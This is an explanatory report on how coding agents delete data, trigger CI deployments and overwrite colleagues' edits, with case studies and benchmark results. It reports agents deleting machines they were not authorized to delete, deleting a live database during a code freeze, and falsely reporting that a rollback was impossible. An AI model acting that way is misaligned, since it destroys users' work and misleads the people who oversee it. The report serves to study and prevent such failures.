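OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a summary, written by the company's automatic monitor, of an internal case. A user had authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software, which several people can use), numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the summary. The model did not find them in the namespace (a named group of resources) where it looked. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, killed their active processes and force-removed worktrees. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

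The failed search could have meant that somebody had already deleted the machines, that they were in another namespace, or that the user had the names wrong. The agent could have checked other namespaces itself. Only the user could say which machines they meant, and the user was evidently around to object.

The agent also had signs that machines 5, 6 and 7 were in use. Processes were running on them, and `git status` would have shown uncommitted changes. By default, Git blocks the removal of a worktree that contains modified or untracked files, but the force option overrides this check. It is unclear from the summary whether Git had blocked the removal before the agent used force.

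OpenAI classifies the case as misaligned behavior and writes that the model tends to assume actions are allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited them. That description fits this case, since the user had not prohibited deleting machine 6. OpenAI reports that actions this severe are rare, but more frequent than with the previous model. The agent both lacked knowledge and took too much initiative. It did not know which machines to delete, but it did know that these three had different names from the ones it had permission to delete.

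### Replit: data that was not lost

An agent can also report a permanent loss where there is none. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts both the agent and the finished programs. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the application's live database during a "code and action freeze". Lemkin had told it not to proceed without approval, so lack of information does not explain the deletion.

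This may explain why the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway. The AI Incident Database reproduces his post of July 19: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The agent could also have checked whether a rollback was possible. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback includes database changes. The passage refers to the "development environment", so it did not guarantee that the live data would come back, but it was a good reason to try.

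Someone who believes data is gone may stop looking for it, or may overwrite a disk from which a specialist could have recovered it. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club also seemed to have lost more than they had, because the dashboards showed no usable backups while the provider still held a copy. After a deletion, an agent can truthfully report that it has found no copy, but the provider is the one to ask whether a copy exists.

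### What the agents wrote afterwards

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this reply as a written confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises skepticism about the details, since some of them come from the chatbot itself.

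The agent's reply is weak evidence of why it ran the command. The model wrote it afterwards, from a conversation that contained its rules, the destructive command and an angry question, so it would probably have listed broken rules whatever had led to the command. A log can show that nobody asked for a deletion and that the agent opened no documentation, but it cannot confirm that the agent "guessed", because that describes a state of mind. Any reasoning the agent wrote down before the call would be better evidence, but Crane's post includes none. The same caution applies to the Replit agent's statement, reported by Fortune, that it had panicked.

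An agent can also report a deletion that never happened. In May 2026, Railway customer danniel-porto reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's assistant had said it erased a volume and all its data. Railway's automated reply pointed out that the user's screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded", meaning the assistant had proposed them but Railway had never carried them out. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, another customer, johanstivenrengifo, complained that the assistant had deleted a disk holding 400 MB of database backups when asked to analyze a connection error. Nobody answered in the thread, so it's unclear whether that deletion was real.

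An agent's explanation is most useful when it points to something other people can inspect. For the stray `~/`, Claude quoted the command from the user's log, so the finding is as good as if a person had made it.

### The cases compared

| Case | What the agent missed | Could it have found out? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | That production used the volume, and that the backups were on it | Yes, from Railway's interface and documentation; not what the token was for | Railway restored the data |
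| DataTalks.Club | That the state file now listed the live system | Yes, by listing its contents after unpacking the archive | AWS restored a hidden snapshot after 24 hours |
| `$HOME` deletions | The variable's value when the deletion ran | Yes, by printing it | Varied; one user reported losing almost every file on a Mac |
| Nested junctions | Where the deeper junctions led | Yes, by listing them | 48,218 live files lost, and Git's history with them |
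| Virtual machines | Which machines the user meant, and whether they held unsaved work | The first only by asking; the second by looking | Uncommitted work on one machine possibly lost |
| Replit, the deletion | Nothing relevant: it knew of the freeze | Not applicable | Live database deleted |
| Replit, the recovery | That a rollback could work | Yes, by reading the documentation | The rollback worked |

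Most entries in the third column begin with "yes". But these are accidents that made news or that a company chose to publish. Deletions that nobody could have foreseen may get less attention because there is no obvious mistake to write about.

Some of the people closest to the accidents argue that the model matters less than what it could access. Grigorev doesn't blame Claude and says in the Rootly interview that the real problem was a process that let the agent reach production at all. The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, responded to Crane's post with disbelief that a token could have such power and that PocketOS had stored it with its code. Prisma puts more of the blame on database tools whose error messages include the option that bypasses the warning. Neither Prisma nor Crane is a neutral judge, because Prisma has a product to sell and Crane had already contacted lawyers when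 apportioning blame between Cursor and Railway.

At the time of the accident, customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, while a deletion through the API took effect at once. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the same mistaken decision would have left the data recoverable through the dashboard but, as far as the customer could tell, not through the API. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on May 1 that the API now has the 48-hour delay too. The discarded changes in danniel-porto's case are a similar example, since the assistant proposed a disastrous step but the data survived.

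This is strong evidence about the size of a loss, but weaker evidence about how often an agent makes the mistake. PocketOS's token had done no harm until an agent went looking for it. Storage design mostly limits the damage from a wrong deletion, while access rights can also prevent the deletion if they are narrow enough. A credential limited to virtual machines 1, 2 and 3 would have blocked the substitution at OpenAI, but one that let the agent delete any machine would not have.

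## Setting off CI pipelines and other automation

Unlike a deletion, which takes effect where the agent runs it, a push has most of its effects on other machines. After the agent pushes commits to GitHub and Git confirms that they arrived, another machine may test them, publish them or release them to customers. If the release fails ten minutes later, the agent won't know unless it goes back and checks.

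### From event to effect

An automated run starts with an event, which can be a push, a new tag, a merge, a comment on a pull request (a proposal to merge commits, which other people can review first) or a set time of day. The platform compares the event with a set of rules. If a rule matches, the platform starts a job, usually on a fresh machine, and gives the job credentials. The job then runs its commands, which may test the code, publish a package, migrate a database (change its structure) or deploy the software.

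A CI job uses its own credentials, so an agent without a password for the production server can still cause a deployment there. A sandbox that lets the agent push doesn't prevent this, because it restricts commands on the agent's machine and the job runs on a different one. By default, anyone with write access to a GitHub repository can trigger its workflows.

For a push, GitHub Actions (GitHub's CI service) uses the workflow file in the commit that triggered the run (GitHub, 2026). An agent that has read the workflow on `main` and then pushes to an old branch may therefore start an older version with different rules. If the agent edits the workflow file as part of a fix, the edited version runs on the push that contains the fix.

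Some effects come much later. A scheduled job runs whatever is on `main` when it starts, so a change merged on Monday may do no damage until Sunday night. Other effects come from text that the agent never meant as a command. If a bot deploys whenever a comment contains `/deploy`, an agent that comments "we can run /deploy after the sale" triggers a deployment right away.

A CI job that a coding agent triggers may also start another agent. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched more than 196,000 GitHub repositories and found workflows that invoke coding agents in over 6,000 of them. These agents review pull requests, sort issues or change code.

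### What the repository shows

| Link in the chain | Where people configure it | What the files show |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows and path filters | `.github/workflows/` | Everything, for the branch the agent has checked out |
| Git hooks (scripts that Git runs on a commit or push) | The local Git directory, or the server | The local ones only |
| Secrets | GitHub's settings | Their names, but not what they give access to |
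| Protected environments | GitHub's settings | The environment's name, but not whether a person must approve a deployment |
| Webhooks (messages GitHub sends to other servers after an event) | GitHub's settings | Nothing |
| External deployment service | That service's dashboard | Sometimes a configuration file |
| Bot that merges when tests pass | GitHub's settings or the bot's own | Sometimes a configuration file |

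A repository without a deployment workflow may still deploy on every push because an outside service monitors the branch. Such services often leave traces in the status checks on commits, including deployment checks, which GitHub notes are usually created by external systems. An agent can look up what happened after the last push if it has a GitHub login, but not if it is limited to local files.

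Opening a pull request is enough to release a change if a bot merges it as soon as the tests pass and a push to `main` triggers a deployment. Without such a bot, opening one is normally a safe way to propose a change, since nothing reaches `main` until somebody merges it.

### A push that deploys half-finished work

The web shop's deployment workflow might look like this:

```yaml
name: deploy
on:
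  push:
    branches: [main]
jobs:
  deploy:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: production
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - run: ./scripts/deploy.sh
        env:
          DEPLOY_KEY: ${{ secrets.DEPLOY_KEY }}
```

The rule under `on` matches any push to `main`. The job downloads the repository and runs a deployment script with a key from GitHub's settings.

The agent fixes the invoice bug in `billing.py`, runs the tests, and enters `git commit -am "Fix invoice rounding"` followed by `git push`. The `-a` option includes every modified file that Git tracks. The colleague has been working in the same directory, so the commit contains both the agent's fix and her saved, half-finished changes. The push sets off an automatic deployment, and a few minutes later customers are using both sets of changes, although the team had agreed not to release anything that week.

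The agent could have found most of this beforehand. The workflow file is a dozen lines long, `git diff` would have shown changes the agent did not make, and `git log origin/main..main` would have listed the commits a push would send, including any that somebody else had left unpushed. The agent could not have found the agreement about Friday, and the workflow file does not show whether the `production` environment requires a reviewer. If it does, the job would have waited.

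Pushing to a separate branch would not have matched this rule, so the agent could have shared its fix without releasing it. Undoing the release is harder, because pushing a revert starts another deployment and doesn't recall invoices the shop has already emailed.

### A renamed directory whose tests stop running

Now suppose the shop keeps its invoice code in `invoices/`, and a second workflow tests it:

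```yaml
name: invoice-tests
on:
  pull_request:
    paths:
      - 'invoices/**'
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - run: pip install -r requirements.txt
      - run: pytest
```

The path filter saves time by running the tests only when a pull request changes something in `invoices/`. While cleaning up, the agent renames the directory to `billing_docs/`, corrects the imports and runs the tests, which pass. It doesn't update the filter. The next time somebody changes only the invoice code, no path matches and the workflow doesn't start. The other checks pass, so the pull request appears to have passed all its tests.

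Whether anyone notices a skipped workflow depends partly on settings outside the repository. A team can make a check "required", which blocks merging until it passes. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, a required workflow that a path filter skips stays "Pending", so the pull request can't be merged and somebody will investigate. But GitHub advises against requiring workflows that a filter can skip, and a team that follows this advice loses that warning.

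Other setups report success even though the checks never ran. If the filter is a condition on the job instead of the whole workflow, GitHub reports the skipped job as "Success", even when the check is required. Mergify, which sells tools for merging pull requests, describes a common workaround: a second workflow with the same job name covers all other paths and only reports success. After the rename, the invoice code would fall under this second workflow. CircleCI had also planned to report skipped jobs as successful, but according to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, it will not report them at all, partly so that nobody can bypass a required check this way.

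An agent can catch the mistake by searching for the old name, but the search has to include the workflow files. The search program ripgrep skips hidden directories by default, including `.github`. `git grep invoices` would find the filter. After opening a pull request, the agent can also compare the checks that ran with those on an earlier pull request, since a test that didn't run doesn't appear as a failure.

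### Why code passes locally and fails in CI

A CI job usually starts with only the tracked files and the packages listed in the project's manifest (`requirements.txt` in the web shop), while the agent's machine has more installed and stored on it. If the agent installs a PDF library for its fix but doesn't add it to the manifest, the tests pass locally and fail in CI. If it adds the library without a version number, CI may install a newer release that behaves differently. An environment variable such as `DATABASE_URL` may come from an ignored `.env` file, which CI never receives.

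Agents do change their machines in this way. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to flag runs in which an agent altered its environment more than the task required, for example by installing packages. The headline rate was 53%, but in tasks that involved writing code it was between 0% and 10%, depending on the agent and model.

In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) measured how well agents describe the environment their code needs. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist 50 small programming tasks in each of four languages, for 600 runs. They then repeated Claude Code's runs twice to see how much they varied, which brought the total to 1,000. The prompt told the agent that the code would run on a clean Ubuntu machine and asked for a manifest with exact versions. The researchers copied each project into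 a fresh container and ran it. If it failed, they pasted the error into the conversation, up to ten times.

First attempts varied widely:

| Agent | Lowest success rate on the first attempt | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% (Java) | 96% (JavaScript) |
| Codex | 44% (C++) | 88% (Python and JavaScript) |
| Gemini Code Assist | 32% (Python) | 84% (JavaScript) |

Once the agents had seen the errors, at least 94% of projects worked for every agent in every language, and Claude Code reached 100% in all four. Most repairs took one to three rounds. Of the 32 Claude Code C++ projects that failed at first, 28 failed because the code expected a system library that the container lacked, and the agent repaired all 28 after seeing the error message. It could evidently fix the problem but had wrongly assumed that the library was installed.

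These first attempts were harder than much ordinary work, because the agent could not test its code in the container. The tasks were also new, self-contained projects, whereas an agent working in an existing repository has a manifest to start from, though its machine may also have many installed packages that the manifest doesn't list.

In the study's JavaScript programs, about 62% of the packages that a program loaded were missing from the agent's first manifest. These missing entries need not cause failures, because the package manager automatically installs many packages that other packages need. It is more worrying that Claude Code's three runs never declared the same set of packages for any task. If an agent rewrites a manifest from scratch instead of editing it, CI may install a noticeably different set of software.

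### Agents' pull requests that fail checks or break interfaces

In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. People merged 71% of them, ranging from 43% for Copilot to 83% for Codex. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging.

They also read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests to find out why each had failed. CI or test failures accounted for 99 of them, or 17%. More often, nobody had reviewed the pull request (228) or it duplicated existing work (142). The sample gave each agent similar weight, although Codex had written about two thirds of all the pull requests, so 17% is not an estimate for all rejected agent pull requests. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which covers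 only bug fixes, attributes 21 rejections to CI failures, about 7% of its sample.

In most of these cases the pipeline worked as intended and stopped a faulty change before anyone merged it. A change that passes every check but breaks something elsewhere is more dangerous. Suppose the agent renames a function in the web shop and updates every use of it in the repository. If the company's accounting program, kept in another repository, calls the old name, the shop's tests still pass but the accounting program stops working.

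Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, looked for changes of this kind in Python projects. Their program compared the code before and after each change and searched for 17 patterns, such as a removed function or an altered parameter. After filtering, they had 23,333 file changes from agents' pull requests and 36,991 from people's. The agents did better overall but worse in maintenance work:

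| Kind of work | Agents: file changes that could break an interface | People |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.45% | 7.40% |
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

By this measure, "clean up the repo" is riskier for an agent than "fix the invoice bug", possibly because cleanup depends more on knowing who else uses the code, though the study doesn't test this. The study also counts only potential breaks. Two reviewers confirmed that about 95% of a sample of 94 were real interface changes, but some of those functions may have had no users outside the project. The comparison also doesn't control for who gets which task, and people may give agents simpler features and messier chores.

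### The disputed outage at AWS

In February 2026 the Financial Times linked an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers let Kiro change a customer-facing system in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

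Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It called the interruption brief and said it affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default.

Although the two accounts differ in tone, both describe permissions that were too broad. AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production. In its published reply, Amazon doesn't dispute that Kiro chose to delete the environment, but argues that the same problem could have occurred with any tool or through manual action. That is true of the permissions, but it leaves open whether an engineer working by hand would have chosen to delete a live environment to make the change.

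Neither account mentions a CI pipeline, and Kiro seems to have acted directly with the engineer's permissions. Neither explains what Kiro had read about the environment, so it's unclear whether missing information led to the deletion. The case does show how a change can reach production when the usual approval step is absent. The newspaper's sources also described a second incident, involving the Amazon Q Developer tool. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

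A smaller case illustrates the problem of limited context better. After further reports in March about outages in its online shop, Amazon wrote that one outage involved an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. According to Amazon, none of the outages involved AI-written code.

### Approval before a workflow runs

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, a coding agent, runs on GitHub's machines and submits its changes as pull requests. By default, its pushes to a pull request don't start GitHub Actions workflows. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users to inspect the changes first, especially any to workflow files, and then click "Approve and run workflows". If the repository requires approvals before merging, approval from the person who gave Copilot the task doesn't count.

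Since March 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot coding agent's workflows run without human approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that waiting for approval delays test results. The documentation warns that skipping approval may give unreviewed code write access to the repository or access to its secrets.

GitHub designed this gate mainly for security, and it misses several of the routes described above:

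- It applies to Copilot. If Claude Code or a local Codex session pushes with the user's login, GitHub treats the push as the user's own.
- It holds back Actions workflows, but not an outside service that reacts to a webhook.
- It covers pushes to the pull request. Merging is a separate event, and a person who approved a test run may not realize that the merge will deploy.

The approver may also know too little to judge the request. They see the proposed changes but may not know what a secret gives access to or what the team agreed about Friday.

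Other features reduce how often a person checks the agent's work. GitHub's *One-click fixes for failing Actions with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a button that lets Copilot investigate a failed job and push a fix. With the newer Agent Merge feature, Copilot monitors a pull request and fixes whatever blocks merging. Since September, Copilot's approval can count toward the required number if an administrator allows it, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). GitHub withdraws that approval when somebody pushes new commits.

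GitHub has also added controls that work outside the workflow file. In June 2026 it released a public preview of rules that specify who may trigger workflows and which events may start them. A team could give a local agent its own account with permission to push code, and use these rules to stop it from triggering workflows. From December 2, 2026, GitHub also blocks `pull_request_target` by default in public repositories (GitHub, *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). This event can start a job with access to the repository's secrets even when the pull request comes from a stranger.

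GitHub offers "agentic workflows" for agents that run inside Actions. These workflows start with read-only access and leave writing to separate jobs with limited permissions. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that these protections don't cover custom jobs or write permissions that a team grants directly.

The Copilot gate would not have helped in the web shop, because the agent pushed straight to `main` with its user's login. Requiring a reviewer for the `production` environment would have held the deployment regardless of who pushed, and the reviewer might have remembered the agreement about Friday.

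## Overwriting the work of people and other agents

When the agent in the web shop pushed too early, the colleague's half-finished changes reached customers, but she still had her work. She would lose it if the agent read `billing.py` before she saved her changes, then wrote the file from that older copy. This is called a lost update, in which one writer works from an older copy and overwrites another's change without noticing.

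### Nine minutes on billing.py

| Time | What happens | What `billing.py` then contains |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent reads the file and starts work on the rounding bug | The original code |
| 10:06 | The colleague saves a new discount rule | The original code and the discount rule |
| 10:09 | The agent writes the whole file from its 10:00 copy, with the bug fixed | The original code and the rounding fix |

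The write succeeds, and the tests pass because nobody has written a test for the discount rule yet. Even a careful reviewer would miss the loss, because `git diff` shows only the rounding fix. It compares the file with the last commit, which never contained the discount rule.

The colleague may still have her text. Some editors keep the undo history when they reload a file that has changed on disk, so she can recover her version if she notices in time. If she had more unsaved changes at 10:09, the agent's work can also be lost. When she saves at 10:12, her version, which never contained the rounding fix, replaces the agent's. VS Code and Vim check whether the file on disk has changed since they opened it and, if it has, warn the user before saving over it.

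### Checking the version before writing

An agent's tools can do the same check:

```
read:    text = contents of the file
         seen = hash(text)
edit:    new_text = text with the change made
write:   if hash(contents of the file now) == seen:
             save new_text
         else:
             refuse, and start again from "read"
```

A hash is a short value computed from the text, and in practice any change to the text changes the hash. At 10:09 the hashes would not match, so the tool would block the write. The agent would read the file again, find the discount rule, and fix the rounding in the new version.

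The idea comes from *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (1981), a database paper by H. T. Kung and John Robinson. Most databases at the time prevented conflicts with locks, so a transaction (a group of reads and writes that belong together) often had to wait for another to finish. Kung and Robinson let each transaction work on private copies without locks. Before a transaction's changes took effect, the database checked whether another transaction had changed anything the first had read. If so, the first started over. They called this optimistic because it relies on conflicts being rare.

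It suits coding agents well because starting over means rereading a file and redoing an edit, which takes seconds. A lock would keep the colleague out of `billing.py` for as long as the model took to produce its edit.

Claude Code's file-editing tools require Claude to read a file before changing it, and the edit fails if the file has changed on disk since Claude read it. Codex edits files with patches, which contain the lines to remove, the lines to add and usually a few unchanged lines around them. If Codex can't find the old lines in the current file, the patch fails.

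Matching lines is a narrower check than comparing the whole file. At 10:09 the lines with the rounding bug were still there, so a patch would have changed them in the current file and left the discount rule in place. The colleague also can't keep blocking the agent by saving every few seconds, as she could if the tool compared a hash of the whole file. But the agent still hasn't seen the discount rule, so its fix may not fit with that rule.

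GitHub's API has a similar rule. A program that updates a file must supply the hash of the version it is replacing, and GitHub rejects the update if that version is no longer current.

Git rejects an ordinary `git push` if the remote branch has commits that the local branch lacks. `git push --force` skips this check and replaces the remote branch with the local one, dropping any commits a colleague has pushed that the local branch lacks. People use it after rewriting history, such as by combining several small commits into one. With `git push --force-with-lease`, Git rejects the push if the remote branch's current commit differs from the one it recorded at the last download.

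This check can fail because some editors run `git fetch` in the background every few minutes, which updates the record of the last download. If the colleague pushes a commit and the editor fetches it, the comparison succeeds even though the agent has never looked at her commit. The agent can avoid this by noting the hash of the branch's latest commit when it reads the branch and putting that hash in the command, as in `--force-with-lease=main:3f2a91c`.

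### Commands that skip the check

An agent with a shell can change files without using the harness's editing tools. The following commands don't check whether anyone else has changed `billing.py`:

| Command | What it does to the colleague's saved, uncommitted changes | Can Git bring them back? |
|---|---|---|
| `git restore billing.py` | Replaces the file with the staged version, or the last committed one if she has staged nothing | No, apart from what she had staged |
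| `git reset --hard` | Returns every tracked file to the last commit | No, though `git fsck` may find contents she had staged |
| `git stash` | Puts them aside and returns the file to the last commit | Yes, until somebody drops the stash |
| `cat draft.py > billing.py` | Replaces the whole file with the agent's draft | No |

The copies that Claude Code saves before an edit don't help here, because it makes them only for changes through its own file tools.

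All four commands have ordinary uses. `git restore` quickly discards a failed attempt, which works well for a programmer who is alone in the repository. Before using it, an agent has to know that every uncommitted change in the file is its own.

`git stash` deletes nothing, but it can lead to a loss a few steps later. Suppose a test fails and the agent wants to know whether it was already failing before the rounding fix. It runs `git stash`, runs the tests on the last commit, and then runs `git stash pop` to restore the changes. In the meantime, the colleague's discount rule is missing from `billing.py` too. If she saves the file during that time, `git stash pop` stops with an error, because it would overwrite what she has just saved. The stash is still intact, but the agent may run `git restore billing.py` to get past the error, and that deletes her latest save. Testing the old commit in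 a separate worktree would have avoided the problem.

Commands that edit text in place, such as `sed -i`, are less dangerous to other people's edits. They read the current file and change only the lines that match, so the discount rule would normally survive. A short script that the agent writes to fix a file also works on the current text if it opens the file and changes a line. But if the agent has pasted the file's new contents into the script, running it replaces the file with a version based on what the agent read at 10:00.

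### The gap between the check and the write

The algorithm above can still overwrite the colleague's changes if the colleague saves in the short time after the tool compares the hashes and before it writes. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Databases avoid a gap between checking and writing by doing both in a single step that nothing else can interrupt, and Git servers do the same when they accept a push. Ordinary files are harder to protect. A program can lock a file on Linux or macOS, but the lock normally only stops programs that check for it, and most text editors don't.

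The risk depends on the length of the gap between the check and the write. At the assumed rate of half an edit an hour, a ten-millisecond gap inside an editing tool would coincide with a save about once in 700,000 writes. If the agent runs `git status`, sees a clean directory, thinks for a minute and then runs `git reset --hard`, the chance of a save during that minute is about 1 in 120. The agent checks first in both cases, but in the second the check and the write are separate tool calls with the model's reasoning between them.

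In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied this problem in language-model agents, focusing on attacks such as someone swapping a configuration file after the agent has validated it. They built a benchmark of 66 realistic user tasks and tried three countermeasures: rewriting the prompt, monitoring for state changes, and fusing tools so that a check and the action that depends on it happen in one call. Together, the three reduced vulnerabilities in the runs from 12% to 8%.

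A gap of a few milliseconds may be a serious flaw in a security setting, because an attacker can time an action to fall within it. The same gap may matter very little in a shared repository, where a colleague would save a file during it only by chance. The long gaps between tool calls matter in both settings.

Few papers study this problem in agents. A 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two, *Mind the Gap* and a study of browser agents. The latter found the same race in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

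### Whose change is it?

A version check protects the colleague's work only until the agent has read the new version. After that, the hashes match, and the agent can overwrite her change deliberately because it has misjudged where the change came from.

Suppose the agent runs the tests at 10:20 and one fails in the discount code. `git diff` shows 40 changed lines in `billing.py`, of which the agent wrote six. It now has to decide whether the other 34 are its own mistake, with little evidence in the workspace. Git records an author only when somebody commits. The operating system records when a file last changed, but normally not which program changed it.

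The agent's best evidence of which edits are its own is its conversation, which contains every edit it made through its tools. Compaction can remove those edits. If the summary contains only "edited billing.py to fix rounding", the agent may well take all 40 lines for its own work. An agent that was nearly always the only writer in its training environments would have further reason to assume so. It sees broken code that it apparently wrote and restores the last committed version, which is good practice if the code is all its own.

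OpenAI observed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. This is consistent with this explanation, but also with others. For example, the model might recognize that the edits belong to somebody else and remove them anyway because they get in the way of the task.

The agent can decide whether to revert a change without being certain who made it, because one possible mistake does more damage than the other. Suppose that wrongly reverting the colleague's work loses her two hours, while wrongly leaving the agent's own faulty code means five minutes of cleanup later. If p is the probability that the change is the agent's own, reverting it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 120 minutes and leaving it has an expected loss of p × 5 minutes. Reverting is better only when p is above 120/125, or 96%. These numbers are invented, but reverting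 somebody else's uncommitted work will usually lose more time, so an agent that is only fairly sure the change is its own should leave it alone or ask.

An agent can also undo its own edits without working out who made every change in the file. For each edit in its log, it can replace the new text with the old. If the colleague has since changed those lines, the text no longer matches and the reversal fails, as it should. `git restore` lacks this protection because it works on the whole file. The log does miss changes that the agent caused indirectly, for example by running a formatter over the entire repository. The agent will wrongly leave those changes in place because they look like somebody else's work, but that mistake is easy to fix.

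People also misattribute changes. In March 2026 a user blamed Claude Code for resets in a repository that turned out to come from another tool the user was running. Git's reflog alone would not have identified the source. It records when a reset happened and the name configured in Git, so resets by the user, an agent and a background program can all look the same. Comparing the reset times with the agent's command log is a better test.

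The same caution applies to complaints on Cursor's forum, where users have described edits that disappeared while an agent was working. Users would see the same result whether the agent wrote from an old copy of the file, the agent deliberately reverted their edits, or the editor had a fault, so their posts aren't evidence of how common each cause is.

### Edits that merge cleanly and break together

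Two writers can also damage each other's work without overwriting any of it. Suppose the agent fixes the rounding bug by changing `invoice_total()` to return whole cents instead of euros, and updates every place that calls the function. Meanwhile, the colleague writes a new payment reminder in `reminders.py`, which calls `invoice_total()` and treats the result as euros. They changed different files, so Git merges their work without reporting a conflict. A customer who owes €45 then gets a reminder to pay €4,500.

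This is a conflict of meaning, also called a semantic conflict. Git can't detect it because it compares lines of text, and most file-editing tools can't because they check only the file they are about to write. Kung and Robinson's stricter method made a transaction start over if anyone had changed anything it had *read*. An agent following that rule would note the hash of every file it relied on and compare them all before writing. If the colleague used an agent, this would warn it that `billing.py` had changed since it wrote the reminder. The rule would also raise many false alarms, since an agent may read dozens of files to change one, and most changes to them are harmless.

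Separate worktrees or machines prevent lost updates during the work, but conflicts of meaning can still surface at the merge. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested how well agents avoid them. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents start from the same version of a repository and must each add a different feature. The features are compatible, since the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests, but they usually require changes to overlapping code. In 77% of the tasks, even the researchers' own separate solutions conflicted.

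Each agent worked in its own container and saw only its own feature. The two could message each other at any time, and each message appeared in the recipient's next prompt. At the end, the researchers merged the two sets of changes and ran both features' tests on the result. They had trained a small model to resolve trivial merge conflicts, such as differences in indentation, so that the agents didn't fail because of them.

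Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. The single agent had more work to do but had information about both features. The difference was largest for tasks of medium difficulty, because little can go wrong in easy tasks and a single agent also fails most of the very hard ones.

Messages made merge conflicts much rarer but did not raise the success rate. This may be because the agents told each other where they were working, which was enough to avoid editing the same lines, but did not agree on how their code would fit together. Khatua and colleagues found vague and late messages, unanswered questions, and agents that broke explicit promises. Some agents overwrote changes, believing everything would merge cleanly. In rare cases, pairs did well by dividing up roles or parts of the code,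 or by negotiating.

Those models are now more than a year old. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues tested newer ones in November, including Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, for *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026). Their setting is closer to the web shop, because two people give separate tasks to two agents that may not know about each other.

The 155 pairs of tasks are of two types. In complementary pairs, the two agents' code has to work together across a shared interface. In one simplified example, one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. The edits merge cleanly, but the combined code fails. In contradictory pairs, both agents have to change the same code in ways that don't combine automatically, for instance because both use the same position in a function's argument list.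 A solution that satisfies both requests exists, but somebody has to know about both requests to find it.

| Claude Opus 4.8 | Contradictory pairs | Complementary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, each unaware of the other | 16% | 57% |

Each agent usually passed the tests for its own task, but in the contradictory pairs, the merged code typically satisfied only one of the two requests. Three open-weight models, tested in both Claude Code and Codex, showed the same gap, with averages of 19% and 53% for unaware pairs.

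The 57% seems high for two agents that had to match an interface without any contact. Both were copies of the same model, so they may have made the same guesses about names and formats. If so, a person and an agent would match less often.

Telling an agent that another one was working did not help significantly. Letting the agents message each other recovered only a small part of the difference and used more tokens. They mostly wrote about the right things, such as the shared function, but read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Agents that took turns, each starting from the other's finished code, succeeded in about half of the cases. A version check has a similar effect, since it makes the second writer look at what the first has done. But the code doesn't show what the first writer was asked to achieve, which may be why agents taking turns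 did worse than one agent with both tasks.

Good tests made a much larger difference. The benchmark's tests covered both requests at once, and when the single agent could run them while it worked, its success rates rose to 98% and 100%. In the web shop, a test that sends a reminder for a €45 invoice and checks the amount would have exposed the problem with cents and euros, but someone would have had to write it before the two changes were combined.

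The researchers chose or designed the tasks in both benchmarks to interact. The benchmarks measure how agents handle two jobs that affect the same code, but they don't measure how often this happens in an ordinary project.

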